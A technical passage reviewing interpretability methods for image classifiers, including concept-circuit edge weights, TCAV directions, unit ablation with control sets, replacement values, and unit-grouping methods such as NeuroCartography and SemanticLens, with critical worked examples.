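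As a control, Massidda and Bacciu randomised the concepts of a circuit and found an average weight of zero, so the calculation does not generally tend to give positive results. An average of zero could still come from large positive and negative weights that cancel out, so the spread of the random weights also matters. If they ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, a single weight of 0.368 would be unremarkable, though a circuit with only positive weights would still be unusual.

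### Positive weights from overlapping masks

"Placental" is a kind of "vertebrate", and mask propagation makes every placental pixel a vertebrate pixel too. The two directions therefore learn to activate on many of the same pixels. The later direction depends on information from the earlier layer, where the earlier direction gives high weights to units that distinguish those pixels. A positive edge weight is therefore likely regardless of what the two labels mean.

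Identical masks don't guarantee a positive derivative, though. Suppose two units in the earlier layer both fire on every animal, but the earlier direction uses only the first unit and the later direction depends only on the second. The derivative is then zero. The formula treats zero as "not positive", so this edge would get a weight of −0.5, as if the influence were strongly negative. A positive weight is thus some evidence of a real connection between the directions, but it doesn't show that the connection exists because the concepts are related.

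The randomised control can't settle this, since most random pairs of concepts are neither related in meaning nor labelled on the same pixels. Pairs with only one of these properties would be more informative. "Cat" and "dog" are close in WordNet, but their masks hardly overlap, so a positive weight between them would need another explanation, such as a shared feature like fur. "Wheel" and "car" are far apart in WordNet, but many wheel pixels lie inside a car's outline. If edges between pairs like "wheel" and "car" were as strong as those between animals, similarity in WordNet would add little to what the masks already predict.

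Kim and colleagues' method for separating related concepts could also help. They found that related concepts often have similar directions, so they trained the classifier to tell one concept from the others instead of from random images. For stripes, the counterexamples were dots and meshes. A "placental" direction trained against birds, reptiles and fish would have to rely on features that distinguish placentals from other vertebrates, so an edge from it would be better evidence of that particular concept's influence.

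The weight also excludes every location outside the later concept's mask. It would still be 0.368 if the vertebrate direction raised the placental direction on roofs and roads just as often as on dogs. Calculating the same share for locations outside the mask would show whether the effect is specific to animals.

### Limits of a local derivative

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. Suppose a later unit outputs the larger of two inputs, as in max pooling, and the inputs are 5 and 4.9. A small increase in the first input raises the output by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to that input is 1. But setting that input to zero would lower the output only from 5 to 4.9. A positive derivative therefore doesn't show that the later concept depends heavily on the earlier one.

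The edge weight also uses only the sign of the derivative. If a direction raises the later activation by 0.01 at 87 locations and lowers it by 1 at the other 13, the weight is 0.37, although the total effect is a reduction of about 12. Kim and colleagues mention using the size of the derivative instead. Averaging it over the labelled locations would distinguish strong influences from weak ones, but the units would need a common scale to compare the averages between layers.

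### Directions that detect something else

A direction can score well and still detect something other than its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this for 148 object concepts from Broden, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they trained one classifier on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, and a second to recognise images that the first had wrongly accepted as containing the concept.

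The second classifier had no labelled examples of the concept but still recognised it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. For cars, both classifiers seemed to rely partly on roads and vegetation. Broden's annotations have gaps, so some of the wrongly accepted images may have contained the concept without a label. However, the synthetic images that most activate the two directions also show the surroundings.

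Massidda and Bacciu train their directions on outlines, which should make this less of a problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared both kinds of training. They measured each direction's accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, on ordinary images and on images with randomly replaced backgrounds. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for the concept came from inside its outline.

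| Training | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | one per unit and position | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Whole images | one per unit | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outlines | one per unit and position | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outlines | one per unit | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Massidda and Bacciu's directions most resemble the last row, which has the best accuracy with random backgrounds, but even there less than a quarter of the positive evidence comes from the object. Their directions are probably better than this figure suggests, because those in the animal circuit also had to reach an F1 of 0.5 on the validation images, and a direction that fired mainly on grass couldn't do that. But a direction trained with outlines can still detect the wrong thing. The one for cars seemed to respond to shiny metal,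 and one for "vertebrate" could likewise respond mostly to fur. The edge from "vertebrate" to "placental" would then show that the representation of fur in one layer affects its representation in the next.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for the concept "dog" with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A small step in the dog direction raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, which would give an edge weight of 0.2. For most other classes the score was close to 50%, but it was also higher for some correlated classes, such as primates. In several late layers, the step had no clear effect on the predictions for dog breeds. A weight around 0.2 can therefore reflect a real relation, but that relation can fail to show up in some layers.

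### Separate directions for reading and writing a concept

A direction that detects a concept perfectly may still be the wrong one for measuring the concept's influence. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas distinguish the decoding direction, which detects a concept, from the encoding direction, along which the activations change when the concept becomes stronger. Both can be necessary because the same units also carry other information, which the detector has to cancel out.

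For example, let α be the strength of "animal" at some location and β the strength of "grass". Suppose one unit has activation α + β and a second has activation β. Subtracting the second from the first gives α, so the decoding direction is (1, −1). But a stronger animal changes only the first unit, so the encoding direction is (1, 0). Now let a later direction have activation α + 3β, which is the first unit's activation plus twice the second's. Adding the encoding direction to the two units' activations raises it by 1. Adding the decoding direction lowers it by 1, because this also removes some grass, so the derivative along the decoding direction has the wrong sign even though that direction detects animals perfectly.

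TCAV and Massidda and Bacciu's edge weights both use the decoding direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues follow earlier researchers in recommending the encoding direction for tests that change the activations. One can estimate it from the detector's output z and the units' activations x:

encoding direction = cov(x, z) / var(z)

The covariance measures how each unit's activation varies with the detector's output. In the example, if animals and grass vary independently, the formula gives exactly (1, 0). In images with many concepts, the concepts often don't vary independently, since a location that shows a car can't also show a tree. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use only locations where the detector finds the concept.

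They tested this estimate on artificial activations with three concepts and two sources of unrelated variation. When they supplied the true strength of each concept, the estimate recovered the encoding directions perfectly, but it was less reliable when they also included locations without the concept. This confirms that the formula works on data that fit its assumptions, but real activations may not be simple sums of independent concepts.

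The practical difference may also be small in some networks. If a concept is either present or absent, the formula reduces to the difference between the average activations with and without it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated this difference for their 148 concepts and found it surprisingly similar to the directions of ordinary classifiers. But they had only 100 training images per concept, so the similarity may not hold for directions trained on many thousands of locations. Massidda and Bacciu could calculate both directions from the activations they already record and check whether the edges in the animal circuit have the same signs with both.

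## Testing a group by removing its units

A high alignment score shows that a unit fires on a concept, but not that the network uses the unit. Suppose a unit fires on every shirt in Broden, but the weights that carry its output to the next layer are all close to zero. Its label is correct, yet the network would recognise clothing stores just as well without it. Researchers can detect this by ablation, in which they set the output of chosen units to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged and check which images it now gets wrong. They don't retrain the network before this check, because retraining can make up for many missing units.

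### Ski resorts in VGG-16

Bau and colleagues first removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, one at a time, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. They used balanced accuracy, which gives the class and all the others combined equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. The four units that mattered most to "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed sets of units together.

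| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network can barely recognise ski resorts without the 20 units most important for that class. When only those 20 units are kept, it recognises ski resorts almost as well as before, but hardly anything else. Other classes behave similarly. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

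Bau and colleagues chose these units for their importance to the class, not for their labels. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on other images, so the drop isn't due to chance, but they did select the units to produce a large drop. The experiment shows that the network relies on a few units for each class, and the labels of the top four fit ski resorts well. It doesn't show that removing units chosen only for labels such as "snow" or "mountain" would have caused as large a drop.

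They did choose units by label in another experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" reduced the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3%. Other objects stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows behind the missing trees. This is good evidence that a label can identify units that matter in a generator, but it may not apply to a classifier, whose units respond to a tree already in the picture rather than help to draw it.

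### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

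Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance changed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

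*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the layer's units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

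Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average over all classes. A 0.2-point drop in the average over 365 classes is a total of about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. If the removal instead took one point from every class, overall accuracy would fall almost four times as much. Units that help a little with every class therefore look more important by this measure than units that matter a lot to one class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found both kinds, along with some units that didn't matter.

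The largest drop in any class can also mislead, since some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If a removal changed predictions at random, so that each class lost about 8 correct answers and gained about 8, the net change would have a standard deviation of 4 images, or 2 percentage points. The worst of 365 classes would then typically lose about 6 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points are far larger than this, but a drop of 10 is less impressive than it seems. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer. This usually hurt the worst-hit class less than removing single units did, although chance affects both measurements.

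Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a unit's concept labels predict the damage from removing it. They used the IoU scores of units in three copies of AlexNet to train a classifier that predicts which class a removal will hurt most. In two other copies, it was right for 38.7% of the units. Picking one of 365 classes at random would be right 0.3% of the time, though always picking the most common answer would do better. This result links the concepts units detect to how the network uses those units more directly than the ski-resort experiment does. However, across all units, the damage to the worst-hit class correlated less strongly with a unit's highest IoU than with its class selectivity.

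Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that removal only shows how a trained network uses the units it has. It doesn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive α encourages them. Discouraging them lowered a ResNet-18's average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The researchers also checked that the networks hadn't simply moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

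A network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a selective bed unit, but a network that has one may still depend on it. The relevant measure for testing a group in an existing network is therefore how much removing its units harms performance on each class.

Class selectivity also differs from alignment with a concept. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A unit with an average activation of 10 for each animal class and 1 for every other class would be an excellent animal detector, but its selectivity would be only 0.25. A unit with an average activation of 10 for a single class and 1 for the rest would score 0.82. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features other than classes, so their results are only weak evidence about units labelled "animal" or "clothing".

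### The clothing circuit in AlexNet

Massidda and Bacciu tested AlexNet's clothing circuit, the one with the similarity cut-off of 0.2, by measuring top-5 accuracy for each class. This measure counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five classes the network ranks highest. The circuit contains 27 hidden units, each with a recall score above 0.3 for at least one of six concepts: "clothing", "garment", "trouser", "sweater", "shirt" and "jersey".

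For comparison, they removed only the units for "jersey", the circuit's most common concept. The table lists only the five worst-hit classes for each removal, so it gives just an upper limit on the drop for any other class.

| Scene class | Drop without the circuit | Drop without the jersey units |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing store | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gift shop | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Dressing room | 0.05 | at most 0.02 |
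| Fabric store | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Closet | 0.03 | at most 0.02 |
| Hardware store | at most 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Castle | at most 0.03 | 0.02 |

In one respect, this tests labels better than the ski-resort experiment, because Massidda and Bacciu chose the units by their concepts, without looking at their effect on any class. Four of the five worst-hit classes are places where one would expect clothes or fabric. But when they removed only the jersey units, the worst-hit classes included hardware stores and castles.

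The comparison with the jersey units shows much less, because they are part of the circuit, and removing all 27 units should usually do more damage than removing some of them, whatever their labels. Massidda and Bacciu don't state how many jersey units there are. Jersey is the most common of the six concepts, so at least 5 of the 27 units must detect it. If exactly 5 do, the drop for clothing stores is 0.010 per jersey unit removed, compared with 0.003 per unit for the whole circuit. The two figures would be equal if there were about 17 jersey units. Removing the other clothing units may therefore add no more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen units.

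The difference is also small. If Massidda and Bacciu used the Places365 validation images, which number 100 per class, drops of 0.08 and 0.05 correspond to 8 and 5 photographs. A difference of three photographs could easily be chance, since three coin tosses all land on the same side a quarter of the time. For fabric stores, removing fewer units did slightly more damage.

Top-5 accuracy may hide much of the effect. If "clothing store" falls from the network's first guess to its fourth, the prediction still counts as correct. So we can't conclude that the 27 clothing units matter less than the single bed unit, because the 23-point drop from removing the bed unit seems to be in ordinary accuracy.

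### Control sets of equal size

A proper control would remove 27 units outside the circuit, matching the number the circuit has in each layer. Matching by layer matters because Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. The test should exclude the output layer, because removing its unit for "clothing store" would damage that class regardless of what the hidden units do.

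Comparing a group with one random set of units isn't enough, as *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) shows for a model that removes noise from images. Removing 140 selected channels reduced a measure of the model's response to an illusion by 43.8%. Removing 140 random channels reduced it by 4.7% on average, but the results for 95% of the 500 random sets ranged from an increase of 21.4% to a reduction of 28.2%. A comparison with only one of these sets could have made the selected channels seem far more important than they were, or only somewhat more important than random ones.

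With many sets, one can calculate how often chance alone does as well:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random sets)

The number of random sets limits how small p can be. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared each group of units with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer, so the smallest possible p for one group was 0.05. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses 320 random sets, so p can be as low as 0.003. A few of those 320 sets included neurons that the model relied on heavily, which is another reason to draw many.

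Random sets of equal size may still differ from the circuit in how strongly their units activate. If two units have equal outgoing weights, removing one with an activation of 5 changes the next layer five times as much as removing one with an activation of 1. *Calibrated concept profiles* describes this as ablation favoring units with large activations. The control units should therefore have activations similar to the circuit's. Matching the size of their weights would also make sense, because Zhou and colleagues found that weight size predicts both overall and per-class damage.

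The images used for this matching determine what the comparison can show. Each of the following controls has 27 units from the same layers:

| Control set | What it rules out if the circuit does more damage to clothing classes |
|---|---|
| Random units | The damage comes only from the number of units and their layers |
| Units with the same average activation on all images | The circuit's units are just unusually active |
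| Units with the same average activation on images of clothing stores | Any units that are active in clothing stores would do |
| Units from a furniture circuit | Any units with object labels would do |

The third control is the strictest test of the labels because its units are just as active in clothing stores but may respond to lamps, floors or shelves. The fourth also allows the reverse test, since removing the furniture circuit should harm recognition of furniture stores more than recognition of clothing stores.

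Before removing any units, researchers should name the classes on which they expect performance to drop. They can then subtract the average drop across all other classes from the average drop across the named ones. A group whose removal lowers performance equally on every class would score zero.

Hod and colleagues grouped units by the strength of their connections or by how similarly they fired. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing these groups caused a drop in accuracy roughly 13% to 50% larger than removing random sets did, depending on the grouping method. But the gap between the most and least affected classes was smaller than for random sets, so the damage was less specific to particular classes. In a ResNet-18, removing the average group did no more damage than removing a random set.

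Removing the whole circuit also doesn't test the links inside it. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tests such links by recording the 50 image patches that activate a unit most, removing selected units from the previous layer, and counting how many of the 50 are still among the unit's top patches. For comparison, the same test was run on 100 random sets of the same size, and few of them changed the top patches more than the selected units did. In the clothing circuit, one could remove the earlier "shirt" units and check whether a later "clothing" unit still responds to shirts. Unlike the edge weights, this would measure the effect of removing the units completely.

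### Redundant units

Removal can also miss units that the network uses. Suppose a later unit fires if the sum of two shirt detectors exceeds 1, and each outputs 2 when it detects a shirt. If researchers remove either detector, the other still outputs 2 and the later unit still fires, so neither detector seems important. If they remove both, the later unit stops firing. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to experiments that remove one unit at a time.

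Removing a whole group disables the copies inside it, but not those outside it. For example, a shirt unit with a recall score of 0.29 would miss the cut-off for the clothing circuit and keep working. The drop of 0.08 may therefore understate the circuit's importance.

AlexNet probably has many such copies, since its fully connected layers use dropout, which switches off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several places. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer did far less damage to the class it harmed most.

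One way to look for copies is to lower the alignment cut-off in steps, each time removing the resulting larger circuit and, for comparison, control sets of the same size. If the damage to the network's recognition of clothing stores suddenly rises well above that caused by removing the controls, the smaller circuit did not include all the copies.

Researchers can also keep the selected units and remove the others, as Bau and colleagues did with their 492 units. Cao and colleagues ran both tests on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. Keeping only the units selected for a class preserved far more accuracy than keeping an equal number of random units. Removing the selected units in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random units had little effect. Like the ski-resort units, the selected units were chosen for their influence on the network, so a strong effect was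 to be expected.

### Replacing activations with values other than zero

Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it can also give later layers an input they never normally get. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and a later unit adds it to some evidence for clothing and subtracts 10. The first unit normally gives the later one almost no information. But if the first unit is set to zero, the later unit receives the evidence minus 10 and may never fire, so researchers would wrongly conclude that the first unit detects clothing. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with average activations instead.

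In AlexNet, this is more of a problem for values taken before the rectifier, such as the direct output of a convolution, than for values taken after it, where zero is an ordinary value that means the unit isn't firing.

Several alternatives come from research on language models. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares most of them, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds replacing an activation with its most common value. The table applies the alternatives to a unit whose activation is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest.

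| Method | Replacement for this unit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero may be unusual for other units |
| Mean | 1 | The unit never has this value |
| Most common value | 0 | It ignores how often the unit fires |
| Optimal constant | whichever value gives the lowest loss | Someone has to search for it |
| Resampling | 0 or 10, taken from another image | It can add a concept that isn't in the image |

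Replacing activations with their mean works well for the unit that stays between 9 and 11, because it removes only the small variation around 10. For a unit that fires rarely, it gives every image the same weak signal for the concept. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that mean replacement did more damage than zeroing in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The mean also depends on the images used to calculate it. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean replacement and resampling remove only information that varies within those images. If researchers took the mean over clothing stores alone, every clothing unit would keep a typical clothing-store value, and the network might still recognise clothing stores. A mean over all 365 classes would remove most of the units' evidence for a clothing store.

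Resampling gives each unit a value that it has on some image, but the values may not fit together. If a "shirt" unit gets its activations from a picture of a wardrobe and a "clothing" unit from a picture of a beach, the later layers receive a combination that may never occur. To avoid this, researchers can copy the activations of all 27 units from the same image. For a test on clothing stores, that image should come from an unrelated class, such as kitchens, and they should average the results over many such images. They should also replace the activations of the control sets in the same way, because otherwise a difference in damage could come from the replacement values instead of the units.

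## Grouping units without a concept hierarchy

Massidda and Bacciu's groups start from labels, so a missing label or a wrong WordNet sense can put a unit in the wrong group. Other methods first group units that behave alike, and a person or a program names the groups afterwards. These methods can group units that fire on teddy bears even if no dataset has outlines of teddy bears.

### NeuroCartography

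Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, group the units of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, after training on ImageNet. They compare only units in the same layer and do so in two stages:

1. For each unit, find the 200 images out of 1.2 million in which its activation peaks highest. Put two units in the same preliminary group if they share enough of these images.
2. Within each preliminary group, draw up to 100 of the members' top images. In each image, mark the cells where a unit's activation is above zero. Put two units in the same final group if their marked cells overlap enough.

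Both stages measure the overlap s between two units with the IoU formula, over images in the first stage and over cells in the second. The first stage may join car units and road units, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage should separate them, because the units fire in different places. Park and colleagues saw the first stage join detectors for curves of different orientations and the second stage separate them.

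### Hashing instead of comparing every pair

A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Park and colleagues use hashing to avoid comparing most of these pairs. In the first stage, a program shuffles the list of all images and records, for each unit, which of its 200 top images comes first in the new order. Two units get the same result with probability s, because every image in their combined sets is equally likely to come first, and the results match only if that first image belongs to both sets.

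The program repeats this with many shuffles and divides the results into b bands of r results each. Two units go into the same group if all r results agree in at least one band. A single band agrees with probability s^r, so

probability of grouping = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The first stage uses r = 3 and b = 2,000, and the second uses r = 15 and b = 20. For an overlap of 0.8 in the second stage, s^r is 0.035 and the probability is 1 − 0.965^20, or 0.51. For an overlap of 0.9, the probability is 0.99.

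| Overlap s | First stage | Second stage, one image | Second stage, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last column matters because the second stage joins two units if they match in at least one of the sampled images. The column assumes the same overlap in all 100 images and new shuffles for each. Under these assumptions, an overlap of about 0.6 is usually enough to join two units, so the second stage is less strict than the formula for one image suggests. Overlap also varies between images, so a single photograph in which a car unit and a road unit both fire almost everywhere could put them in the same group.

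The first stage is very lenient. Two units usually stay together even if they share only 36 of their 200 top images, an overlap of 0.1. Park and colleagues chose r by checking whether the example patches in the resulting groups looked coherent, so these settings may need adjusting for another network.

The calculations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes took less than 24 hours on eight graphics processors. Most of that time went into computing activation maps.

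NeuroCartography groups whole units, so it can't split one between a cat group and a car group. Park and colleagues mention a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Massidda and Bacciu's method can split such a unit because its nodes are pairs of a unit and a concept.

### Connections between the groups

NeuroCartography weights the connections between groups separately for each class. For each image of the class, it takes an earlier unit's activation map and applies the weights that lead to a later unit. The largest value in the result determines whether the connection between the two units is a major path for that image. The connection's influence is the number of images for which it is a major path. The weight between two groups is the average influence over all pairs with one unit in each group.

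Suppose an earlier group has two units and a later one has three, which gives six connections. The weight between the groups is 10 if one connection is a major path for 60 images and the others for none, and also if each connection is a major path for 10 images. The weight therefore doesn't show whether one unit or the whole group carries the signal. It depends on how large the signal is, unlike Massidda and Bacciu's edge weights, which use only the sign of a derivative. But it counts only strong positive signals, so if one group suppresses a later one, the weight between them would be small or zero.

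Users can also activate a group without an image. The program sets every cell in the maps of the group's units to 1, passes these values through the later layers and displays the groups that respond. When Park and colleagues activated a "dog face" group, "furry dog face" and "bear face" groups responded in later layers. The step from "dog face" to "furry dog face" goes from general to specific, unlike a step from "cat" to "animal". This result is weak evidence about ordinary images, though, because no photograph would produce a map with the same value everywhere.

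### How people judged the groups

Park and colleagues tested the groups on 244 Mechanical Turk workers. Each task showed example patches for six units. In most tasks, five units came from one group and the sixth was an intruder from elsewhere in the network. In the rest, all six were chosen at random. Workers selected the units that belonged together, if any, and described what those units had in common.

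| Source of the units | Wrong selections | AUC | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups picked by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Random units | 30.6% | none | not reported |

A selection was wrong if it included an intruder. In the random sets, selecting any unit was wrong. The AUC is the probability that a true member was selected by more workers than an intruder was. The last column shows how similar different workers' descriptions of the same group were, as measured by a language model. Descriptions of different groups had an average similarity of 0.30.

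People therefore agreed fairly well about what NeuroCartography's groups have in common, although they selected the intruder about twice as often as in groups picked by hand. The task may have been easy, because the intruder could come from anywhere in the network, such as an edge detector among dog-face detectors. A harder test would take the intruder from the same preliminary group, such as a road unit among car units, to check whether the second stage separates such units. The study didn't remove any groups from the network, so it can't show whether the network relies on them.

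### Co-activation graphs

NeuroCartography groups units within one layer, whereas *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) connects units from any layers, including the output units for the classes. Horta later derived the taxonomies for the comparison with WordNet from such co-activation graphs, which link units whose average activations have a rank correlation above 0.3.

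The Louvain algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are sets of units with more and stronger links among themselves than chance would produce. A score called modularity measures this difference. For MobileNetV2, a network with 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the graph had 4,012 units and 184,144 links, about 2.3% of all possible pairs. Ten runs of the algorithm gave the same three communities of classes:

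- deer, dog and horse
- frog, bird and cat
- airplane, ship, truck and automobile

With a setting that favours larger communities, the two animal communities merged. A random division of the ten classes into groups of six and four would have a 1 in 210 chance of separating the animals from the vehicles. So the network's activations contain this distinction, although nobody gave the algorithm a hierarchy. The finer division agrees less well with WordNet, since it groups cats with frogs rather than with dogs. Modularity was 0.489 for both divisions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

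This evidence concerns ten output units out of 4,012. Horta and colleagues consider it plausible that hidden units for parts of animals belong to the same communities as the animal classes, but they leave testing this to later work. They removed single units in order of their PageRank, which is high for a unit with strong links to other high-scoring units. In all three networks, accuracy fell sharply when they started with the highest-ranked units and stayed stable for longer when they started with the lowest. This shows that central units matter overall, but testing the communities would require removing units from one community and checking whether accuracy falls most on that community's own classes.

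Horta and colleagues acknowledge that averaging each map loses the location of the activity and that the 0.3 cut-off, which they chose by trial, biases the communities. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, report that the modularity of such graphs, a measure of how strongly they divide into communities, is closely related to a model's performance. Monnier Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, have since built co-activation graphs from the encoder layers of transformers.

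### Cars and roads, and two breeds of dog

These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A car unit and a road unit each fire on 10% of all images, and they fire together on 5%. They share 50 of their 200 top images. In a typical street scene, the car unit fires on 20 cells and the road unit on 40, with 4 cells in common. Two other units detect dogs, one huskies and the other poodles. Each fires on 1% of all images, they never fire on the same image, and Broden's label for both is "dog".

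| Measure | Car and road | Husky and poodle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sharing a preliminary group in NeuroCartography | 99.7% | 0% |
| Overlap of the activation maps | 0.07 | 0 |
| Correlation over all images | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| WordNet similarity of the labels | 0.13 | unlimited |

(For the WordNet similarity, "car" and "road" each have a probability of 1/500 and their closest common ancestor has 1/10.)

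A co-activation graph links the car unit to the road unit but doesn't link the two dog units. Label-based circuits link the two dog units if they are in different layers, but don't link the car and road units. NeuroCartography's second stage groups neither pair. Park and colleagues describe a group of units for the faces of different dog breeds, but such a group requires each unit to respond to several breeds, so that the units' top images overlap.

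Both groupings are reasonable. Cars and roads belong together for a network that has to recognise streets, and a scene network could well combine the two units. The husky and poodle units belong together if the question is where the network represents dogs. Removing the car and road units should make the network worse at recognising street scenes, while removing the dog units should make it worse at recognising dogs of both breeds. One could test these predictions by removing each kind of group from the same network and comparing the effects with those of removing control sets of equal size.

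### Aligning units with a knowledge base

A group or unit found without labels still needs a name. *Wider Vision* (Liu, Delany and McKeever, 2021) takes names from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a leopard is a cat" and "a cat has a nose". It builds one graph from ConceptNet and another from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The second graph links each class to the features that correlate most strongly with it. An alignment program then places both graphs in one space, so that a class and its ConceptNet entry lie close together. Each feature takes the name of the nearest ConceptNet entry.

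The program learned from 90% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the remaining 10%, the nearest ConceptNet entry was the correct one in up to 43% of cases. Liu and colleagues reached 43% with "is a" facts and only a tenth of the links, but accuracy fell below 10% when they included more than 40% of the links. Results were slightly worse with facts about parts ("has a").

The 43% result is far above chance, but part of the agreement comes from how the graphs were built. The network's classes were linked wherever ConceptNet links them, so the network's graph already contained some of ConceptNet's structure. Using "is a" facts also brings in a hierarchy from outside the network. The result applies only to classes, whose names are already known, and not to the hidden features that need names.

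Each feature in this graph is also one cell of a unit's activation map. VGG-16's last maps have 7 by 7 cells, so its 512 units give 25,088 features. In a published example, eight features lie close to "screen" and "television". Their index numbers all differ by multiples of 512, so this apparent group of television detectors is probably a single unit at eight positions.

Liu and colleagues name two further problems. Many facts in ConceptNet aren't visual (for example, that a cat desires to meow), and a feature that detects a screen in one image may detect a window frame in another.

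### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compare units by what their top images show, even if two units have no image in common. For each unit, SemanticLens works as follows:

1. Find the images that activate the unit most, typically 30, and crop each to the region responsible.
2. Turn each crop into a vector with a foundation model, a large model trained on many kinds of data. For ImageNet networks, this is Mobile-CLIP, which gives pictures and texts vectors in the same space.
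3. Average the vectors. The similarity of two units is the cosine similarity of their averages.
4. Compare the average with the vectors of a list of words. The unit gets the closest word as its label, unless an empty text fits at least as well.

Crops of huskies and poodles should have similar vectors, so SemanticLens can group the two dog units even though they never fire on the same image. It can also group units from different layers or even different networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs.

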